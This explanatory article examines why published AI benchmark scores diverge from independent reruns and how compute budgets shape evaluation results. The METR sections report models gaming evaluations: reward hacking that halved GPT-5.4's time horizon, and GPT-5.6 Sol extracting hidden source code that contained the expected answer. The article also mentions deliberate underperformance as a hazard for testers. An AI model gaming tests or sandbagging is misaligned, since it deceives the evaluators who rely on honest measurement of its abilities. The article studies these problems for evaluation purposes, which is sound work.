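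| Model | Developer | Published DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

On these numbers Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was well behind, but tests run by others favored Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 66 points on its general index and Muse Spark 1.3 61, about the same as Astra. The team behind Ruby on Rails, a free framework for building websites, runs its own coding test. Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%, tying with Claude Opus 5 for first place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which beats Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, scored 84%. These results don't refute the DeepSWE scores, because a model can be better at one kind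 of programming than another, but they are a good reason not to choose a coding model from one benchmark.

Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, keeps a public leaderboard on which every model takes the whole test four times in the same harness. When the web agency Tenten checked it on 4 September, the leaderboard listed Gemini 3.8 Flash at 74%, in line with Google's figure, and had no entry for Muse Spark 1.3 (*Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4*, 2026). Meta had run its own model in the leaderboard's harness, copied its competitors' scores from the leaderboard, and published no margin of error. On 113 tasks, its lead of 1.4 points over the models at 74% is fewer than two tasks. Meta's claim to first place is therefore weak even if it ran the test perfectly.

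Meta's 75.4% score also came from a "max" reasoning setting that customers couldn't use yet because Meta was still testing its safety, while Artificial Analysis tested a setting already on sale. Meta labelled the setting in its table, but a company that bought the model because of that score would have got a different configuration from the one Meta tested.

### Copied scores and different marking rules

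Developers rarely run every model in their tables. Marie found that Google and Meta disclose taking competitors' scores from public leaderboards or from the competitors' own announcements. OpenAI's row for the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four numbers from Anthropic's table. One of them, 37.3%, is the score that the software company Vellum lists for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Marie doesn't object to quoting a competitor's score if the conditions match. The danger is that a developer runs its new model in a carefully tuned harness but compares it with competitors' older scores from less favourable settings.

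Developers don't consistently understate their competitors' scores in the September tables, though. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Meta also reported 46.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic reported 19.6%. Marie suspects that the two companies used different versions of the benchmark, or different harnesses, budgets or scoring rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* states that, for the first Muse Spark, the policy was to use either a competitor's own score or Meta's rerun, whichever was more favourable to the competitor.

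On the hacking test ExploitGym, OpenAI compared Astra with Anthropic's Mythos instead of Fable 5.1, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos runs with fewer safeguards, so the comparison is fairer to Anthropic's technology but less relevant to most buyers, who can get only Fable.

The scoring rule can even change which model scores higher. *Muse Spark 1.3*, from Meta, reports two sets of results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, Opus 5 beats Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9%. If only finished tasks count, Muse Spark 1.3 leads by 32.0% to 31.4%. Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5 on this test, which is higher than both of Meta's figures for the model.

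### How far settings can move a score

When Meta launched the first Muse Spark, it reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Artificial Analysis got 39.9% using a different mode of the model. *Life After Llama* attributes Meta's figure to a "contemplating" mode and the lower one to the ordinary "thinking" mode.

The harness matters most on tests where a model works through many steps with tools. Epoch AI found that changing it moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Using the same harness for every model can also put some models at a disadvantage. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own coding tool, according to the company announcement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. An outsider who tests the model in a different tool may get a lower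 score than a customer using Meta's tool would.

Outsiders also make mistakes that lower a model's score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies, which should have made no difference. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others refused requests because too many had arrived at once. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three reasoning levels performed alike. These faults affected newer models more, which is a problem for benchmarkers, who want to publish soon after a launch. The software that connects a tester to a model can matter even more. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 points between its own interface and a standard one.

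Scores move a little even when nothing about the test changes. In *What a benchmark score actually measures*, the evaluation company LayerLens reports testing one model twice in the same harness and getting 70.6 and then 72.8. A rerun two points below the published score is therefore weak evidence that the published score was wrong.

The best-known gap between a published score and a rerun is for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but the released version solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The scores probably differed because OpenAI tested a different version of the model, with more inference compute and on a different selection of problems. Epoch AI has run FrontierMath itself on later OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4.

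### Choosing what to publish

Llama 4 is a clearer case of selection. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked 32nd. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer and changed their rules.

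Developers can also leave out results for innocent reasons. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3, because of trouble with its testing infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves. That range is wide enough to change which of two closely matched models ranks higher, but much too narrow to explain a gap like the one on FrontierMath.

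Some apparent gaps between published and independent scores come from comparing different models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, contrasts a published top score of 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, from Claude Fable 5, with a best result of roughly 59–61% in independent runs by the data company Scale. Scale hadn't yet tested the newest models, including Fable 5, so the difference of roughly 20 points doesn't show whether the published score was exaggerated.

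Selection is the hardest of these problems to detect from outside, because a rerun can confirm a published score without revealing the tests that the developer ran and left out.

### Faults that a rerun repeats

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several problems that can mislead any tester. A model may deliberately underperform, which matters most for safety tests, but the other problems also affect ordinary benchmarks.

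**Contamination** means that the model saw the tasks, or something close to them, in training or could look them up during the test. Testers can estimate its effect by writing a private set of equally difficult questions and subtracting the private score from the public one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes such a comparison across 20 models, in which some public scores were up to 16 points higher, though the private questions may have been a little harder. A drop between two different benchmarks is weaker evidence of contamination. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, but DeepSWE is also harder.

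Keeping questions secret doesn't entirely remove the problem. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a case from Epoch's own run of the benchmark in which the model seems to have found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work on one problem. The mathematician who wrote the problem hadn't known about the paper.

Models can also fit their work to the examples they receive. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, compared 14 models' scores on test cases they could see with their scores on hidden ones. Thirteen scored 10 to 22 points higher on the visible cases, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher. On two computer-aided design tasks, Argon came first on the visible cases but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. The overall ranking barely changed, so the gap matters more for judging a particular model than for comparing the whole field.

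**Broken problems** have a wrong answer key, missing files or a marking script that checks for something that isn't in the instructions. They usually lower scores, although a task that accidentally includes the solution in a file can raise them. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, an extreme case in a respected benchmark. The Decoder cites a study of 445 benchmark papers that found flaws in nearly all of them, in their definitions, choice of tasks or statistics. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the test, according to LayerLens.

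**Refusals** mainly lower the scores of outsiders with ordinary accounts, who, unlike developers, can't switch off the safeguards. Outsiders and developers may therefore report very different scores that are both correct. OpenAI recommends that testers report how many answers were affected by refusals.

**Reward hacking** means getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In the earlier example of a program that misplaces orders from 29 February, a model might find the twelve hidden checks and write code that passes them without fixing the fault, and the marking script would record a success.

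### How reward hacking halved GPT-5.4's result

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon reflects how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays experts to do most of them to find out how long they take. The model then gets six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, much as Epoch AI does for its capabilities index, with the length of the task standing in for its difficulty:

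chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

The chance of success is 50% when the task is exactly as long as the horizon, and lower for longer tasks.

METR checks for reward hacking before calculating the result. AI models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the marks. METR first calculated a horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, which it added to its results in April 2026. Reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped giving credit for those.

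The curve helps show how large that change is. With an invented slope of 0.7, a model with a 13-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 13-hour task, while a model with a 6-hour horizon has a 31% chance. A modest number of changed marks can have this effect if they fall on long tasks, because those tasks determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%.

Checking the score requires someone to read what the model did, because an outsider who repeated METR's test and only counted passes would probably have got close to 13 hours again and concluded that the number was sound.

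Reading it doesn't always produce a usable answer. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
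| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. It usually counts cheating attempts as failures. This is sensible, since the model didn't do the task, but it can underestimate ability, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. Excluding those attempts removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different results from the same model.

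### How often reruns confirm the developer

Published scores on simple question-and-answer tests usually hold up. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own reruns on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, using one leading model from each of eight developers. GPT-5 scored 85.7% as published and 84.5% in the rerun. Even Llama 4 Maverick, whose Arena entry had caused trouble, scored 69.8% as published and 67% in the rerun. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. However, the comparison could only have detected gaps of at least about four to six points, and one of the published scores came from an outside tester that the developer had endorsed.

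In a broader comparison, SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* matched 194 scores published by developers in 2026 and earlier with independent scores for the same model and test. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap didn't differ significantly between Chinese and American developers. The matching relied on an AI model, and an audit of the project found 27 problems with its methods. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* also calls a gap of 0.2 points "typical", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.

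If published scores do tend to be higher than outsiders' reruns, that still doesn't establish dishonesty. Differences in settings would cancel out on average if both sides chose them neutrally. Developers may choose settings that flatter their models, but outsiders may also use worse test harnesses and lose points to faulty hosting, which would produce a gap in the same direction.

In *Coding claims vs hard evidence*, the aggregator LLM Stats found a correlation of 0.79 between claimed and independent coding results for 49 models. Developers' claims are therefore a decent guide to which models are better at coding. But a correlation can't detect inflation that everyone shares, because it would stay the same if every developer added five points to their scores.

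Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 public results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Under a looser grouping, the share was only 7.2%. Neither figure shows whether the developer's score was higher.

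None of the cases above shows that a developer made up a score. The large gaps with known causes come mostly from differences in settings, and Meta's Arena entry comes closest to deception. But nobody has tried to rerun the tests behind most published scores, and developers make it hard to do so properly. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained only 16.6% of them on average. Some of those settings may be in footnotes that the database missed. Without the settings, a tester who gets a different score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the two used different settings.

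## How much a score depends on the compute budget

Testers often fail to report the compute budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reviewed 61 launch posts, system cards, papers and leaderboards covering seven hard benchmarks, and found that 42 did not state a token limit. This omission matters because extra inference compute changes scores a great deal on some tests and helps some models more than others.

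### GPT-5.5 and the benchmark grid

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026) that a single score per benchmark hides both what a model can do and trends that matter for safety. (Test-time compute means inference compute.) His main example is GPT-5.5. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he recalled that people doubted it was much better than GPT-5.4 for the first few hours, until they had tried it, because it led by only a few percentage points on some rows of OpenAI's benchmark grid.

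Brown says this is because GPT-5.4, at its highest setting, reasoned for much longer than GPT-5.5 did. In a hypothetical example, an older model scores 80% using 100,000 tokens per task and a newer one scores 82% using 40,000, so the grid shows a gap of two points. If the older model were also limited to 40,000 tokens, it might score 70%, and the gap would be twelve points.

Brown gave no figures in the interview, and the comparison he prefers favours his employer's model. But it would also expose a developer that raised its score only by using more compute. He pointed out that anyone can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best answer, and publish a higher number for the same model.

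Brown says that recent models in a good harness can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, so testers can no longer avoid choosing a budget by running every model until it stops improving. That was practical with GPT-3, which could do little more with $10 million than with $10. He recommends that evaluators publish curves showing how capability changes with compute, and that benchmarks and safety frameworks allow for realistic heavy use of compute. Where a curve is impractical, he would accept a score at a stated budget. For very large budgets, he suggests projecting the curve from smaller ones, though he admits that there has been little research on how to do this.

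### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends more compute by exploring several hypotheses at once. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, lists scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, but no safety results. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that he couldn't find a system card either. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said that its safety framework didn't require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some and would publish them.

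Brown replied that the critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to build a harness that used even more compute could already get abilities well beyond Deep Think's. If developers routinely measured what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of inference compute, adding Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro would probably have made little difference to safety.

His argument assumed that the model underneath hadn't changed, but the new Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released about a week later. The scores on ARC-AGI-2 help to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the extra compute:

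| Model | Standard mode | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Deep Think raised the old model's score by 14 points, at about 100 times the cost according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. It raised the new model's score by 7.5 points. In standard mode, the new model scored 46 points higher than the old one. Most of the jump therefore came from the new model, which didn't have a model card yet, so Calvin was right to want one.

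Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports safety tests in Deep Think mode. In cybersecurity, the mode performed considerably worse than the standard one once Google accounted for cost, and it showed no higher capability even with a lot of compute. This supports Brown's view that Deep Think itself added little danger, at least in that area, but for a different reason than his, because here the extra compute didn't help. Mowshowitz also objected that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is much of the difficulty, so a product that does it for the user makes the ability easier to misuse.

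### The UK institute's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of compute more systematically. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers also reused the institute's results from two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and the other with five.

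On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple harness. When its transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part so that it could continue. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model had five runs at each task with feedback on its answers and five without. The feedback was whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that an AI judge marks against doctors' checklists. In the runs without feedback, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

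The researchers then drew capability curves, which for most of the tests show the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by a given number of tokens. They compared each curve's value at the budget that published evaluations usually allow with its value at the largest budget they tested. The last column below divides each gain by log₁₀(largest budget / usual budget) to give points per tenfold increase in tokens. Where the usual budget is a range, the calculation uses its upper end.

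| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
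| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Terminal-Bench appears to gain almost nothing from extra compute, but the researchers went only 37% above the top of its usual compute range. Per tenfold increase in compute, it gains more than Humanity's Last Exam. The small increase also explains an apparent conflict with the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), which reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement comes before 7.3 million tokens, where the measurement of Terminal-Bench's 1.3-point gain begins.

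The top of the range, 7.3 million tokens, is also higher than the usual budget. Terminal-Bench limits time rather than tokens, and this is an estimate of how many tokens models use within its longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so for a typical task on the official leaderboard, a bigger budget would probably help by much more than the 1.3 points.

The cybersecurity tests have no comparable usual budget, but all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 short hacking challenges. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) had earlier found gains of up to 59% on such attacks between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. In the later data, two of the five models leveled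 off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

In earlier work with the security firm Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. In its example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might score 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A single attempt at 50 million tokens is still affordable, with runs costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but the total rises quickly with many tasks and repeated runs.

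### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher by solving tasks that the older one couldn't, succeeding more often on the same tasks, or using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if it succeeds in at least two separate runs, so that one lucky success isn't enough. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens needed to solve them.

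The researchers left out The Last Ones, which is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six of the other benchmarks and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models sometimes take on harder tasks that need more tokens, which could hide an improvement in efficiency. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve. The results were similar, though FrontierMath had too few such tasks to include.

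In his example, Brown attributes GPT-5.5's advantage to efficiency, which shows up when both models have the same limited budget. But an advantage in reach may appear only when the budget is large, because even a new model that can solve a very long task will fail it, as the old one does, if it runs out of tokens halfway. A grid can therefore understate progress if the older model used more compute or if neither model had enough. Averages also hide some setbacks. The institute reported in July that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

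### From two hours to fourteen

The AI Security Institute estimates time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but it sets the chance of success at 80% instead of 50%. It found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon for frontier models from about 2 hours to about 14.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, the institute compared human working time with the successful run that used the fewest tokens. As a rough guide, it says that a one-minute task takes an AI agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. These figures rise faster than its fitted curve, on which a task 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times as many tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours,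 and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one. The AI Security Institute says the longest task in this set takes 12 hours, so any estimate above that is an extrapolation. It adds that the tasks aren't long enough to show how quickly the latest models become unreliable on longer work.

The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the institute had estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every eight months at the small budget would double every five months at the large one. Both rates can be correct because they describe what people can do with different budgets, so anyone who bases a forecast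 on one of them needs to state the budget.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens can give a model one attempt of 10 million tokens or ten attempts of 1 million each. The single attempt uses compute serially, which lets the model build on earlier work and correct mistakes. Separate attempts use it in parallel, which helps when a fresh start might succeed where another attempt went wrong.

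McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the same total budget. With ten attempts, a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. HealthBench has no right or wrong answers, so they counted a score above the median, 0.38, as a success.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
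| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

In *RL for LLMs* (2026), slides for a Stanford course, Brown says parallel methods are faster but use compute less efficiently. The results for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam seem to contradict him, but they credit the model with the best of ten answers, and a patient who received all ten wouldn't know which one to follow.

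The HealthBench gain may also come partly from marking errors. The AI judge scored 17% of the answers that the researchers checked at least 0.20 too high, and about as many at least 0.20 too low. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out, which would be true of an average. But when one good mark in ten attempts is enough, each extra attempt is another chance of a mark that is too high. This problem doesn't arise on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

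On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from separate attempts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long attempt.

### Feedback that users may not have

Extra compute is more useful when a model is told whether its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the researchers found no significant effect of feedback on the share of tasks models eventually solved.

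Whether a real user has such feedback depends on the work. A programmer can run the code, and a hacker can see whether an attack succeeded, so the feedback in the cybersecurity tests is fairly realistic. Someone with an unanswered research question usually has nobody to check a dozen attempts, so the lower figure for Humanity's Last Exam is the better guide for them.

Even the results without feedback are somewhat inflated, because a run kept its credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The capability curves can therefore never fall. When the researchers graded only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't drop, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a second AI model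 pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The institute thinks more compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. HealthBench fits this explanation, since the six models had no tools and their scores all levelled off within the usual budget. Humanity's Last Exam fits it less well, because its score rose by 8.3 points without tools or feedback. But a flat curve can also result from the harness, which ended a run when a model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended this way, so the models never used their full 10 million tokens. A harness that pushed them to try something different might have raised their scores.

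### Whether the ranking changes

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models on budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens per question and found that the leading model can change with the budget. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B led at 256 tokens with 62.4%, against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 94.9%, and Llama had fallen below second place.

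These budgets are tiny by current standards, and an answer that ran out of tokens counted as wrong. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B still failed to finish 59.7% of its answers on GPQA Diamond. Some of the reversals therefore reflect which model writes shorter answers. That is useful to a buyer who needs short, cheap answers, but it is weak evidence about models that work for hours.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models "overthink", losing correct answers on 3% to 19% of questions when they have more tokens, even after the researchers excluded unfinished answers. This evidence is weak because the paper describes the budget only as a cut-off, and the researchers used a setting meant to produce the same answer every time. A model that finished within 512 tokens should then give an identical answer with a limit of 1,024. If the models didn't know the limit, the changes may be random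 variation in the service that ran them.

Among the frontier models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, a larger budget mostly changed the size of the gaps between scores. Newer models tended to start solving tasks with fewer tokens and, except on HealthBench, to finish with higher scores, so there is seldom a budget at which an older model would lead. Models released at about the same time by different developers are harder to rank because their scores are often much closer. When three models are almost level, as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were on FrontierCode, a modest difference in compute budget could put any of them first.

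## What evaluators need to compare models fairly across compute budgets

If a modest difference in budget can change which of three models comes first, evaluators need to publish more than one score for each model. They can publish a capability curve, using the mathematics METR set out in a note of 24 July 2026. The curve, s(x), gives the score a model reaches when it may spend x in tokens, money or time. The score can be the chance of solving one task, the share of a benchmark's tasks solved, or a measure with no upper limit, such as how much faster a program runs after the model has worked on it.

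In an invented example, two models attempt the same task at each of three budgets, and every attempt uses its whole budget. The last two columns show the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

| Budget for one attempt | A's chance of success | B's chance of success | A's cost per success | B's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | $2.50 | $4.00 |
| $10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $20 | $20 |
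| $100 | 0.55 | 0.75 | about $182 | about $133 |

Model A is better at a compute budget of $1, the models tie at $10, and model B is better at $100. Either developer could therefore publish an accurate benchmark table in which its own model wins.

Which model a customer should choose depends on how much a success is worth, so METR weighs the score against the spending. Suppose the customer is allowed one attempt. If a success is worth $50, the best choice is A with a $1 budget, which nets 0.40 × $50 − $1 = $19 on average. If a success is worth $1,000, the best choice is B with a $100 budget, which nets $650 on average.

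### Turning a curve into one number

People will still want a single number, and METR's note lists many ways to get one. Five of them matter most here.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x₀), where the tester chooses x₀ in advance | At $10, both models score 0.50 |
| Score at the plateau | s(x*), where x* is the spending beyond which the curve is nearly flat | A has almost levelled off by $10, and B hasn't by $100 |
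| Spending needed for a fixed score | s⁻¹(s₀), the least spending that reaches the score s₀ | A score of 0.75 costs $100 with B, and A doesn't reach it |
| Returns to spending | change in s ÷ change in log₁₀ x | From $10 to $100, A gains 5 points and B gains 25 |
| Expenditure horizon | the largest x at which s_agent(x) ≥ s_human(x) | Needs a curve for human experts too |

Most benchmark grids report scores at a fixed compute budget. This works well if every model's score has stopped rising before that budget. If scores are still rising, the choice of budget determines the size of the gap between models and sometimes which model scores higher. Testers may still have a good reason to keep the budget low, because a low limit keeps a test hard enough to separate models. METR quotes the UK institute as saying that, without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on its hacking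 tasks that it couldn't calculate time horizons. But under a low limit, the score partly reflects how few tokens each model needs.

To report the score at the plateau, a tester has to define "flat". McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their largest budget with the score at half of it:

growth = [s(largest budget) − s(half of it)] / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. A model that scores 59.8% with 5 million tokens and 60.0% with 10 million has a growth rate of about 0.7, so it has plateaued. The measure fails when there is no plateau. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, all six models were still above the threshold at 10 million tokens. The measure also misleads when the harness causes the plateau, as may have happened on HealthBench.

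Measuring the spending needed to reach a fixed score is useful to buyers who need work of a certain quality and to researchers who track how fast AI gets cheaper. However, at a target of 0.50, A and B look identical, although B can go on to reach 0.75. METR points out that this measure would be sufficient if each new generation only reached the old scores for less money. But newer models also reach scores that an older one could hardly have reached at any price.

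Returns to spending show whether a bigger budget is worthwhile, but not how good the model is. A poor model that improves from 1% to 20% has steeper returns than a good one that improves from 90% to 95%. Returns can also change as spending rises. Model A gained 10 points from its first tenfold increase and 5 from its second. For scores without a ceiling, METR suggests the elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in the score for each 1% rise in spending. Points are a poor unit for success rates close to 100%, because going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than from 40% to 45%. METR's alternative is −log₁₀(1 − s), where s is the success rate. It gives 1 for a success rate of 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%.

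The expenditure horizon compares an agent with people. METR (2026) defined it as the budget at which human experts become the better buy. Suppose human engineers make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they cost. An agent makes it 2% faster for $2,000, but spending more on it brings no further improvement. People would need $5,000 to match that, $3,000 more than the agent, so the expenditure horizon is $5,000.

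METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on accounts from two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then spent more than $10,000 running agents on the same problem and estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-measured them, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The Decoder compared these horizons with the estimated $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest, and noted that METR hadn't tested the models released since, such as Claude Fable 5. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do.

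The human side of the estimate is also rough, since it rests mainly on two interviews and an AI model's judgment of past contributions. METR argues that an error there would affect all agents in much the same way, so comparisons between agents should still hold. The measure is also unreliable when the two curves run almost parallel, because a small error then moves the crossing point a long way, and it fails once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves never cross. Another measure in METR's note still works in that case. It divides what people would charge to reach a chosen score by what the agent costs to reach it.

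### The cost of a success

The last two columns of the example show what Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, named the cost-of-pass:

cost-of-pass = C / R

Cost-of-pass is the average amount spent to get one success. It equals C/R, where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is its chance of success, because a model needs 1/R attempts on average if the attempts are independent. With a budget of $1 per attempt, Model A succeeds 40% of the time, so it needs an average of 2.5 attempts, which cost $2.50. If R is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

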